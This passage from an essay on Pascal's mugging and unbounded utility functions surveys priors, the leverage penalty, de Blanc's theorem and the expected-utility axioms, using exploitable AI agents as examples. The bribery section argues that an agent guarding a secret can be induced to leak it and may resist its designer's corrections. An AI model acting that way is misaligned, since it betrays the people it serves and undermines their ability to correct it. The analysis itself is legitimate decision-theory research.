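A more general approach starts with a rule that assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any evidence comes in. Yudkowsky's original post was about the best-known rule of this kind, Solomonoff induction. This rule halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts with a probability of about one in a million. This formalises Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

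This seems to deal with the mugger, because specifying a world with a magician in it takes a long description. In Bostrom's version, the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days would be worth less than the wallet if the story took more than about 60 bits to describe, because 2⁶⁰ is roughly 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, makes the same point about a promise to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), for which 332 bits would be enough. He thinks a full description of the mugger's world might well be longer than that.

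Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. If the mugger adds another arrow, the number takes only a few more bits to describe, so the probability that his promise is true is divided by a small number, while the reward grows by a factor too large to write out in digits.

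For these rewards, p(R) falls more slowly than R^−α for every α above zero. Under this rule, other things being equal, the agent would find a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives easier to believe than a promise of a typical 100-digit number of lives. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, but a typical 100-digit number has no description much shorter than its digits, which take about 330 bits.

One could penalise hypotheses for the time and memory their programs need as well as for their length. Yudkowsky asked whether there was any reason to think such a penalty correct. Under such a penalty, the galaxies are more likely to be tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computing than real galaxies.

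### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in response to Yudkowsky's post. Suppose one person's choice decides the fate of X others. Only about one person in X can be in that position, so an agent that doesn't yet know who it is should put the chance that it has this much influence at about 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. This is the case where α is 1, so before any evidence comes in, a promise to save X lives is worth about one life, whatever X is.

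Unlike the formula of Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, the penalty rests on a claim about the world that someone could accept without having met a mugger. But it depends on rewards being spread over many people. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so there are no other people to make his position unusual. Yudkowsky says that the argument can use points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. This might cover Pascal's case, since very few days in such a long life could decide what happens on all the others. This version would not help an agent whose utility function gives an enormous value to a single event.

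Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty seems to make the agent unable to learn. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), and the agent thinks the chance that he is honest is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows the agent the machine he will use. To find him believable, the agent would need evidence about a googolplex times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't. No human experience could be evidence that strong, because the chance that a malfunctioning brain would produce the same experience is greater than one in a googolplex.

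The same agent would have to reject good science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the data from the world's telescopes. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so if the equations are right, people today have influence over a googolplex of lives. The agent therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

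The penalty does little harm when the numbers are smaller. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that it would give humanity a starting chance of one in hundreds of billions, or even trillions, of being able to do anything about global warming, because so many future people are affected. But a probability of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits of evidence to overcome, where each bit doubles the odds. In Yudkowsky's own example, the 100 billion people who have lived so far settle the fate of 10⁸⁰ future lives. That possibility starts with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ and takes about 226 bits to overcome, which he thinks anyone can get by looking around and noticing that they are on Earth.

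Evidence can change what the agent does even when the promised number is enormous. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/N that the mugger will save N lives, then sees something a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Its probability rises to a billion divided by N, which is still practically zero if N is 3↑↑↑3. But multiplying that probability by N lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so the agent pays the five dollars. It would also pay if the mugger had named a larger number, because the expected number of lives saved depends only on the strength of the evidence.

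This answers much of the objection in the case of muggers. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about an agent that pays while almost certain that the mugger is lying, and suggested that an agent faced with such evidence should ask whether its original probability was a mistake. The dark-energy case seems more serious for methodical science, because a research agent has to get its beliefs right as well as its payments.

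The leverage penalty alone may not keep the expected value finite. If the agent gives a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on for every larger number, each possibility adds one life to the expected value, and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the penalty for long descriptions, so that the terms shrink and the sum should be finite. He said he could see no better candidate, but called the proposal weak and the problem wide open.

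### Many muggers

So far the agent has assumed that refusing to pay brings no chance of the reward. Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's trick lies in this assumption. In their dialogue, a stranger asks Pascal to imagine that he turns the mugger down and one of the mugger's friends gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. This is absurd, but so is the mugger's offer, and Pascal sees no reason to think the friend's reward is less likely. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the objection to Pascal's wager that some other god might reward people for not believing.

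Let p be the probability of the reward if the agent pays, and q the probability of the same reward if it refuses. Paying is worth pR − c and refusing is worth qR, so paying is better by

(pR − c) − qR = (p − q)R − c.

Only the difference between p and q counts. If they are equal, the rewards cancel and the agent is simply down by c.

Under this reply, the agent can still act on small probabilities. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal steps away from the mugger in case the mugger hits him, although the chance of a blow at any given instant is minute. Stepping away makes a blow less likely at each instant, and nothing offsets that reduction. Pascal applies the same reasoning to the slight harm that one car journey does to the climate.

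But the two probabilities have to be very nearly equal. With Bostrom's numbers, p is 10⁻¹⁶, R is 10¹⁸ days and the wallet is worth 1 day. If q is 2% lower than p, the difference is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Paying is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 day more than refusing, so Pascal should pay. For a larger promise, a smaller difference would be enough.

In 2007, commenters on Yudkowsky's post made a similar suggestion, and he answered that an AI that calculates the two probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal. If q is slightly higher than p, the agent keeps its wallet, but for an equally bad reason. It would give up anything worth less than (q − p)R to make sure it could refuse.

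Being unsure which probability is higher doesn't help the agent much either. Suppose it is certain that they differ by 10⁻³⁰, and 51% confident that the difference favours paying. The expected difference is then 0.51 × 10⁻³⁰ − 0.49 × 10⁻³⁰ = 2 × 10⁻³², so for a promise of 10⁴⁰ the agent would pay up to 2 × 10⁸. It refuses at every cost only if the expected difference is exactly zero, which it probably won't be if the agent has any opinion about which probability is higher.

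Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's promise weakens the case for paying, because somebody with unlimited powers would have little reason to want a wallet. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary men in a dark alley would make such a promise to get a wallet, but only one in a million powerful beings would. Then by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the promise makes it about 1,000 times less likely that the man has such powers.

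That seems correct, but it is an argument that p is small, and the agent needs p and q to be close together. If the man has the powers, he still seems at least slightly more likely to reward Pascal for paying than for refusing, since he has just promised to reward payment.

The value of a promise stays below some fixed amount, however large the reward R, only if the difference p − q falls at least as fast as 1/R, the same condition that applied to p earlier. The many-muggers reply makes this easier to believe. The more fantastic the reward, the less idea anyone has of which action would bring it about, so the difference may well shrink faster than p does. But Hiller and Hasan's appeal to symmetry does not establish whether it shrinks fast enough for every reward a stranger can name.

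### Bribing an agent and rewriting its goals

Razdan thinks an exploiter can do something worse than induce single acts. If an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, the exploiter can promise it a large enough reward for choosing B, and can do this for any two outcomes. Since an agent's preferences define its utilities, Razdan argues, someone who systematically reverses those preferences has redefined its utility function and in effect reprogrammed the agent.

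This confuses outcomes with actions. Before the offer, the agent chooses between A and B. Afterwards, it chooses between A alone and B with a chance of the reward. The utilities of A and B haven't changed, so it still prefers A to B. The agent that leaks its secret for a promise of 10²⁷ still assigns the leak itself a utility of −10⁶.

A bribed agent stops leaking secrets when the offer ends, when somebody else promises more for its silence, or when it gets good enough evidence that the promise is a lie, whereas an agent with a new utility function would go on leaking them after the exploiter had left.

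In one respect, though, bribery is harder to guard against. Razdan notes that an agent has a reason to protect its utility function from interference, because a later version of itself with other goals would not pursue its present ones. It has no such reason to refuse a bribe. The agent may even resist a designer who tries to make it ignore these offers, because by its own calculation it would lose an enormous expected gain.

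## When walking away also has infinite expected utility

Razdan's walk-away option has a single outcome, worth zero. But the treasurer might later meet a more honest stranger, or enjoy the eternal happiness that some religion promises. If either chance gives refusing an infinite expected utility, the argument fails at its last step, because the expected utility of accepting, ∞ − c, is no greater than ∞.

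### A theorem about open-minded agents

Peter de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that, for a broad class of agents with unbounded utility functions, no course of action has a finite expected utility.

In each cycle, his agent outputs an action and receives a perception, both coded as whole numbers. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the actions so far, and a policy is a rule that determines each action from the history so far. Together, the environment and policy determine everything the agent will perceive. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it calculates a policy's expected utility by summing over all the environments it considers possible. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal AI, compares policies this way.

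The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- These probabilities do not shrink too fast. Some program can read the description of any such environment and return a positive number that the environment's probability never falls below. If the descriptions form a numbered list, for example, this number could be 1/2ⁱ for the i-th description.
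- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and it is "computably unbounded" from above. This means that some program can look at the beginning of a sequence of perceptions and guarantee that the whole sequence has at least a certain utility, and that there is no limit to how much it can guarantee.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number that a paperclip counter will show on some future date. This agent meets the third assumption as long as the counter can show any whole number. Once the reading arrives, a program can compute the utility exactly.

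The proof looks for environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

1. For any number m, a computer can find perceptions that guarantee a utility of at least m. It tries one possible beginning after another until the guarantee is high enough.
2. Some short programs have enormous outputs. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs (leaving out those that never finish). De Blanc shows that B(n) overtakes every computable function f(n) infinitely often. Suppose instead that f were always at least as large as B, after adding a constant to f to cover any early exceptions. Someone could then write a program that looks up its own place in the list, calculates f there and outputs a larger number. But B at that place is at least as large as the program's output, so it is larger than f, which is a contradiction.
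3. For each n, take the program that outputs B(n) and build an environment that shows the agent perceptions with a guaranteed utility of at least B(n), whatever the agent does.
4. A computer cannot always tell which of the first n programs has the largest output. But it can calculate a lower limit on the probability of the environment built from each of them and take the smallest. Call this 1/f(n), where f is a computable function.
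5. By step 2, B(n) is at least as large as f(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these, the environment's probability times its utility is at least 1.

The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of 1 or more, so it cannot converge to a finite number. The expected utility of every policy, including turning down every stranger, is infinite or undefined.

If the agent's utilities are also computably unbounded from below, the same proof with the signs reversed gives infinitely many terms of −1 or less. The expected utility of every policy is then undefined. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), considers an agent that gives an unknown function a single input and cares about the output. For this agent, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

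Gathering evidence does not help the treasurer, because each environment in the proof first reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far and gives the huge reward later. By Bayes' theorem, perceptions that are certain in an environment cannot make that environment less probable, so even a hundred years of study would not rule out any of these environments.

These environments reward every policy alike, but a small change to the construction stops them from cancelling when the agent compares two policies. Suppose an environment delivers its reward only if the agent's next action is to pay the stranger, and otherwise shows it something dull for ever. Programs can simulate environments of this kind, and others that reward only refusal. When the agent subtracts the value of refusing from the value of paying, the first kind contributes infinitely many terms of at least 1 and the second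 infinitely many of at most −1, so the difference is undefined. This is a problem for the many-muggers reply, which needs the rewards for paying and refusing to cancel.

### Ways out of the theorem

De Blanc lists four ways to escape his result, each of which gives up one of the assumptions.

An agent could care about the world instead of its perceptions. De Blanc thinks the assumption about perceptions may be his most questionable one, because it is like caring about how you perceive your family and friends instead of caring about them. The treasurer cares about lives saved, including those she will never hear about, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. She may still have the same problem if her probabilities depend only on the length of a hypothesis's description, because huge numbers of lives can have short descriptions. De Blanc suggests his argument may extend to some utility functions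 that depend on the world.

The utility function could be one that no program can calculate. De Blanc's example is an agent whose utility is the complexity of its perceptions, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them. This utility has no upper limit, but complex perceptions come only from complex environments (or complex policies), and the probabilities in this example fall much faster than complexity rises. Each policy therefore has a finite expected utility. But it is hard to think of a reason to build such an agent.

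The agent could also consider fewer environments. But if it gives an environment a probability of zero, no evidence will ever convince it that it is in that environment.

The leverage penalty is a less drastic version of this. It sets the prior probability of deciding the fate of X people at about 1/X, which keeps probability times utility below some fixed amount. The penalty can leave every environment with a positive probability. But De Blanc's proof shows that no agent that meets his assumptions can have such a bound, because multiplying f by a constant in step 5 makes infinitely many terms arbitrarily large. So if an agent applied such a penalty to all computable environments, no program could calculate a positive lower limit on each environment's probability from its description.

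De Blanc's last suggestion, and in his view perhaps the simplest, is a bounded utility function, which makes every expected utility finite.

In practice, an AI system can only consider finitely many hypotheses, so the expected utility it calculates will always be finite. But if each hypothesis it leaves out would have added 1 or more to the sum, its choice between taking the gamble and refusing it may depend on which far-fetched hypotheses it happened to consider.

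### Tossing a coin for eternity

In the infinite-outcome case, it takes much less to give walking away an infinite expected utility. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, accepts all of Pascal's premises for the sake of argument and shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

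1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × (a finite number) = ∞,

the same as for wagering for God outright. Hájek calls such plans mixed strategies. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager* spells out why this might appeal to an atheist. With a many-sided die, he gets the full expected utility and will probably avoid the trouble of acquiring a belief in God.

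If he rolls the die and loses, he faces the same choice again. If he reasons as before, he will keep rolling, and given enough rolls he will almost certainly wager for God. But this doesn't show that he has to wager now. With a HULP action, whoever made the offer may also withdraw it after the first roll.

Hájek's argument works even without a coin or a die, because whatever people do, there is some chance they will end up wagering for God. Somebody who goes for a beer to avoid thinking about the wager might still become a believer, and so might a devil worshipper. If an infinite reward follows, having the beer and worshipping the devil both have infinite expected utility. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent should give a positive probability to anything that is not a contradiction, a requirement known as regularity. Hájek notes that he needs this for only one possibility, that the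 agent will come to wager for God by some other route.

On this arithmetic, all actions are equally good. Hájek concludes that practical reasoning would then be useless. He thinks it plainly isn't, so he takes the argument to refute the use of such infinite utilities in decision theory.

Someone who declines the gamble could also receive an infinite reward from another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention supreme pleasure machines, which would give people infinite utility whatever they believed, and a god who rewards only those who do not wager for him.

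Any nonzero chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility. So if an agent might get to play the gamble later, turning it down now doesn't lower the agent's expected utility, as usually calculated.

In the promise case, by contrast, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the stranger is worth half of pR − c, so if paying is worthwhile at all, paying outright is better. Hájek points out that Pascal could have made his argument valid by giving salvation a finite utility large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who will ever live, as long as that person gives God's existence some positive (and not infinitesimal) probability.

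Whether walking away has finite expected utility depends on what the agent believes about later offers. Suppose it gives every promise a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest, however large the promise is. It also expects to meet one more stranger, who will promise 4ⁿ units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive integer n. Each possible promise then adds 10⁻²⁰ × 4ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 10⁻²⁰ × 2ⁿ to the expected utility of walking away, and these terms sum to infinity. An agent that can be exploited because it trusts large promises as much as small ones may therefore already have infinite expected utility from walking away.

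### Three options with the same score

Consider three options that an agent might have:

- the full gamble, which is the St Petersburg gamble for nothing;
- the costly gamble, which is the same gamble at a finite cost c;
- the half chance, in which the agent tosses a separate coin and gets to play only if it lands heads.

The full gamble is obviously the best of the three. But they all have infinite expected utility, so an agent that compares them only by expected utility is indifferent between them and has no reason to avoid the cost c.

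If an artificial agent that guards a secret thinks it might play the St Petersburg gamble some day, keeping the secret has infinite expected utility, just as leaking it in return for the gamble does. An adversary therefore cannot count on the agent to accept that trade. The agent's designer cannot count on it to keep the secret either, because leaking it for nothing has a utility of −10⁶, and subtracting 10⁶ from infinity makes no difference.

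One could add a tie-breaking rule. Hájek discusses the philosopher George Schlesinger's proposal that when expected utilities tie, an agent should maximise its probability of getting the prize. This rule ranks the full gamble above the half chance, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid wasting c.

Hájek also describes a way to do both in the case of Pascal's wager. Each option gets a "heavenly" score, which is the probability of salvation, and an "earthly" score, which is the expected utility of everything else. The agent compares heavenly scores first, and earthly scores only if the heavenly ones are equal. It therefore prefers wagering for nothing to wagering at a cost of c, and wagering at a cost of c to tossing a coin. This works well when there is a single infinite reward, but the St Petersburg gamble has only an endless series of finite rewards, so it needs another method.

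### Comparing the options directly

The philosopher Mark Colyvan suggested in 2008 that an agent should look at the difference between two options in each state of the world, and work out the expected value of that difference. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, gives a slightly extended version of the proposal. For options A and B and possible states s₁, s₂ and so on, the relative expected utility of A over B is

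P(s₁) × [u(A, s₁) − u(B, s₁)] + P(s₂) × [u(A, s₂) − u(B, s₂)] + …,

and A is better if the total is positive.

This gives sensible answers for all three options if the same coin decides the prizes. The full gamble is better than the costly gamble by c in every state, so the total is c. The full gamble and the half chance give the same prize if the separate coin lands heads, but the full gamble is better by the whole prize if it lands tails, so the total is infinite. The costly gamble also beats the half chance, because subtracting c from an infinite total leaves it infinite.

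Colyvan's method gives no answer if a different coin decides the prizes in each option. Either coin may give a much larger prize than the other, and the expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. An agent using the method would therefore have no view on whether to give up a million units to play with a different coin. Meacham objects that changing only which coin is used should not change how two games compare.

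The formula also requires each state to have the same probability whichever option the agent chooses. Meacham imagines someone choosing between a large and a small bet that a coin will land tails. If he makes the large bet, a friend will hear about it and toss a coin biased towards tails. The large bet is clearly better, but Colyvan's method does not apply. The same problem could arise with a stranger who is more likely to have the powers he claims if the agent pays than if it refuses.

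Meacham's solution is to ignore the states and line up the outcomes of each option from worst to best. For the full gamble and the half chance, this gives:

| Share of the probability | Full gamble | Half chance | Difference | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Next 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Next 1/8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Next 1/16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Every further row adds another 1/2, so the full gamble is infinitely better than the half chance. Paying c lowers each outcome by c, so the full gamble is better than the costly gamble by exactly c, whichever coins are used.

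A game with unlimited losses as well as unlimited gains is harder to evaluate. In the Pasadena game, the player wins 2 if the coin-tossing ends after one toss, loses 2 if it ends after two, wins 8/3 after three, loses 4 after four, and so on. The terms of the expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... They add up to about 0.69 in this order, but can add up to anything in other orders. Colyvan's method cannot compare this game with walking away. Meacham doesn't think it's obvious that the method should be able to, but he adopts a proposal by Kenny Easwaran that gives an answer. The agent counts only gains and losses up to some size, then raises the limit and finds the value the total approaches, which is about 0.69 for the Pasadena game.

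This works because the terms of the Pasadena game shrink toward zero. For an agent that meets de Blanc's assumptions, infinitely many terms are at least 1 or at most −1, so we have no reason to expect the sum to converge.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes, as a general rule for choice under uncertainty, that an agent should reject dominated options and may otherwise choose as it likes.

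The full gamble dominates both the costly gamble and the half chance. The costly gamble dominates the half chance only if c is at most 2. At a cost of 3, for example, the costly gamble gives the agent a loss half the time, while the half chance never does, so neither option dominates the other and the agent may choose either. For the same reason, it may choose a certain utility of zero over the costly gamble.

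This rule does not depend on expected utilities, so an agent can apply it even when they are infinite or undefined. An option that carries some chance of eternal bliss and some chance of eternal damnation has no expected utility, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined, but the agent can still compare such options.

One objection is that the rule permits too much, since it seems to allow an agent to turn down an even chance of winning 3 or losing 1. Tarsney replies that agents who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain how much value there is apart from their own choice. Suppose such an agent wants the total to reach some level x. If the rest of the world is up to 3 units short of x, the bet has a 1/2 chance of raising the total to at least x. If the rest of the world is less than 1 unit above x, the bet has a 1/2 chance of bringing the total below x. When the agent's uncertainty is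 spread widely enough, it considers the first case about three times as likely as the second. The bet then raises the probability that the total reaches x, and if it does so for every x, the bet dominates refusing.

This reasoning is much weaker for tiny probabilities of enormous rewards. Suppose the treasurer's budget saves 100 lives for certain, the stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, and her uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread evenly over a range of 10 billion lives. For a level x in the middle of that range, saving the 100 lives raises her chance of reaching x by 100 in 10 billion, or 10⁻⁸. Paying the stranger cannot raise it by more than 10⁻⁹, the chance that he is honest, no matter how many lives he promises. So paying does not dominate keeping the money, and she may refuse.

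If her uncertainty covers a range of 10 trillion lives, however, the 100 lives make a difference with a probability of only 10⁻¹¹, and she can no longer use the argument to justify walking away. Whether she then has to take the gamble depends on how she spreads her uncertainty over extremely high and low totals.

Tarsney claims that taking such a gamble is optional, not that it is irrational. This fits the way many people feel about Pascal's mugging. It is less useful to somebody designing an agent, who still has to decide what the agent will do when the rule permits both options.

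### Infinite numbers of different sizes

With hyperreal numbers, each option still gets a single score, but there are many different infinite scores. A hyperreal number is built from an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Ord's method in *Evaluating the Infinite* calculates an option's expected utility by counting only the prizes up to 1, then only those up to 2, and so on. For the St Petersburg gamble, this gives the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which rises by 1 each time the limit on the prizes doubles. This sequence represents an infinite number, L, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω.

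The half chance is then worth L/2, which is infinite but smaller than L. The costly gamble is worth about L − c, which is more than L/2 for any finite cost c, because L/2 is larger than any finite number.

The word "about" leaves out a difficulty in comparing hyperreal numbers. One hyperreal is larger than another if its sequence is larger at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, but for a set such as the odd numbers, mathematicians have to choose whether it or its complement is large. A consistent choice for all sets is called an ultrafilter, and different ultrafilters can give different answers about which hyperreal is larger.

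Suppose the St Petersburg gamble costs 1 unit, so that its net prizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Counting only prizes up to 3, this costly gamble is worth 1.25 and the full gamble, without the cost, is worth 1. Counting prizes up to 7, the values are 2.125 and 2. The full gamble is ahead at most other cutoffs, but on some ultrafilters the set 1, 3, 7, 15, … counts as large, and the costly gamble scores slightly higher even though it always yields 1 unit less. On other ultrafilters the full gamble scores higher. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if the result is the same on every ultrafilter, so he would have to call this comparison indeterminate. The costly gamble never scores higher if the cost is 2 or more.

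Adding up the terms by the number of tosses avoids the problem. The full gamble is then worth ω, the gamble at cost c is worth about ω − c, and a half chance of the gamble is worth ω/2, so the options are ranked correctly on every ultrafilter. But *Evaluating the Infinite* warns that different ways of arranging the sum give incompatible answers, and the full gamble was worth only L under the earlier arrangement. An agent that uses this method has to arrange all its options in the same way, and it may not be obvious how to do this for options more complicated than a coin game.

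Infinite numbers of different sizes don't by themselves stop the agent from wasting c. The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, also uses such numbers, but counts one as larger than another only if the difference is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger number. On this rule the full gamble beats the half chance but ties with the costly gamble, because c is an infinitesimal fraction of L. Lehmann allows such ties on purpose. He thinks somebody who buys a lottery ticket to win a holiday in Hawaii could reasonably not care whether the losers get a free magazine. That may be reasonable for a magazine, but indifference is hard to defend when the cost is a leaked secret.

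Hájek repairs Pascal's wager similarly, using another such system, the surreal numbers. If salvation is worth ω, tossing a coin for it has half the value of wagering outright. The atheist drinking a beer still has infinite expected utility, but less than someone who wagers outright. The argument can still fail if the probability that God exists is infinitesimal. If that probability is 1/ω, for example, the chance of salvation is worth only 1, which an ordinary finite good could outweigh.

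### What an open-minded agent must choose

Suppose an agent has a probability p of playing the St Petersburg gamble if it accepts an offer, and a probability q of playing it later if it walks away. On the hyperreal method, accepting is worth about pL − c and walking away is worth qL, where L is the gamble's infinite value and c is the finite cost of accepting. The agent should therefore choose whichever option gives it the higher probability of playing, at any finite cost, even if the difference between p and q is tiny. Meacham's method gives the same result, as does Hájek's pair of scores when the prize is salvation.

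Razdan's conclusion covers the special case where q is zero and nothing else gives walking away an infinite value. In that case, a HULP action with infinite expected utility beats walking away at every finite cost, unless the agent follows Tarsney's rule, which permits it to refuse. But an agent that keeps an open mind about its future may never be offered an alternative with a fixed, finite value. Whether it must accept the gamble then depends on the sign of p − q, about which it may have no evidence.

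## Whether the axioms of expected utility allow such preferences

Defenders of expected utility theory usually argue for it from axioms, which are conditions on preferences that look like requirements of consistency. They prove that an agent that meets these axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The second premise of the HULP argument is that an agent with unbounded utilities can meet the axioms. If it can't, an agent that takes the gamble at any finite cost cannot appeal to the axioms to justify its choice.

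Whether the premise is true depends on which gambles the agent has to be able to rank.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known axioms in the 1940s. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. A common modern version has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
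- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that it gets the same third lottery otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some chance of A short of certainty, with C otherwise, is better than B, and some chance of A above zero, with C otherwise, is worse than B.

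An outcome of infinite value breaks continuity. Let A be eternal happiness, B one happy day and C nothing.

1. Any positive chance p of A is worth p × ∞ = ∞, which is more than B.
2. So no positive chance of A is worse than B, which contradicts continuity.

This does not depend on the arithmetic of ∞, because Russell and Isaacs define "infinitely better" without infinite numbers. Suppose someone may go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. The aquarium is infinitely better than the park if, for every positive whole number n, a 1/n chance of the aquarium, and otherwise staying at home, is better than the park. Continuity means that nothing is infinitely better than anything else in this sense, so replacing ∞ with a hyperreal number would not help.

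Continuity is less clearly a requirement of rationality. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who always prefers the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. She can rank every lottery over the three outcomes, and her ranking satisfies the other three axioms. Her preferences are extreme, but they don't seem inconsistent. Russell and Isaacs think the axiom's appeal is its technical convenience.

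*A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, an online essay, mentions a more practical defence. If one outcome is only infinitesimally better than another, the difference matters only when the agent has exactly the same chance of getting either, which is unrealistic. But this gives Maggie a reason to ignore the park, and Pascal a reason to ignore earthly pleasures, rather than a reason to ignore the infinite reward.

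### Why single promises satisfy these axioms

The promise case breaks none of the four axioms if every lottery has finitely many outcomes. Each lottery then has a finite expected utility, even though utilities are unbounded, and an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

Continuity concerns a fixed prize, so an agent can satisfy it and still give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. When the stranger promises to save a trillion people, the treasurer prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of this (worth 1,000 lives) to saving 100 people for certain. At one in 100 billion, his promise is worth only 10 lives, so she keeps the money. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utilities will refuse a gamble on any given prize if the probability is small enough, but will accept a gamble at any given probability if the prize is large enough.

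The St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many outcomes, so it isn't one of these lotteries. Continuity fails again if it is included, because by the truncation argument any positive chance of playing the gamble is better than getting any of its prizes for certain. The gamble is therefore infinitely better than each prize.

### Savage's seven postulates

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent already knows the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His postulates are roughly these:

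- P1: the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2: when two acts have the same consequence in some state, it doesn't matter to their ranking what that consequence is.
- P3: the agent's preference between two consequences does not depend on which event brings them about.
- P4: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the agent prefers some consequence to some other.
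- P6: if the agent prefers act h to act g, it can divide the states into finitely many pieces, each so unlikely that changing the consequence of g or h on any one piece, to anything at all, would not reverse the preference.
- P7: if act f is at least as good as every consequence that act g might have, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most as good", and when the agent considers only the states in some event.

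P6 excludes infinite rewards much as continuity does. At least one of the pieces has positive probability, and making eternal happiness the outcome on that piece would make g better than h.

The first six postulates are enough to give the agent a utility function for acts with finitely many consequences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that three of them are closely related to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The six postulates allow unbounded utilities. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that P7 makes a difference only for acts with infinitely many consequences.

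Together, though, the seven postulates force utility to be bounded. Savage did not foresee this. According to Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered it later, and it appeared in a book by Fishburn in 1970 and in a footnote to Savage's second edition in 1972. The proof supposes that utility has no upper limit and derives a contradiction:

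1. The first six postulates guarantee that there are events of every probability. So there is an act S with a 1/2 chance of a prize worth at least 2, a 1/4 chance of a better prize worth at least 4, and so on.
2. S is at least as good as every possible consequence. For any consequence, some shortened version of S, with finitely many prizes and nothing otherwise, has a higher utility. P7 and P2 make S at least as good as its shortened version.
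3. Change S by replacing its smallest prize with its second smallest, and call the result S⁺. By P2 and P3, S⁺ is better than S.
4. But S is at least as good as every consequence that S⁺ might have. By P7, S is therefore at least as good as S⁺, which contradicts step 3.

Reversing the signs shows that utility must have a lower limit too. Modern statements of Savage's theorem, such as the one in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), therefore specify that the utility function is bounded.

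P7 seems less obvious when applied to a gamble like S. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* first called it self-evident, then changed their mind after considering two St Petersburg tickets, one costing $1 and the other $2. Any payout from the cheaper ticket is worse than owning the more expensive one, so P7 implies that the cheaper ticket is no better, even though its holder always ends up a dollar ahead.

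This could be a reason to bound utility or to reject P7. The essay suggests that someone who dislikes the bound could drop P7, since the first six postulates already cover finite gambles. A bookmaker who can offer only finite gambles could not exploit the omission.

### Ranking every conceivable act

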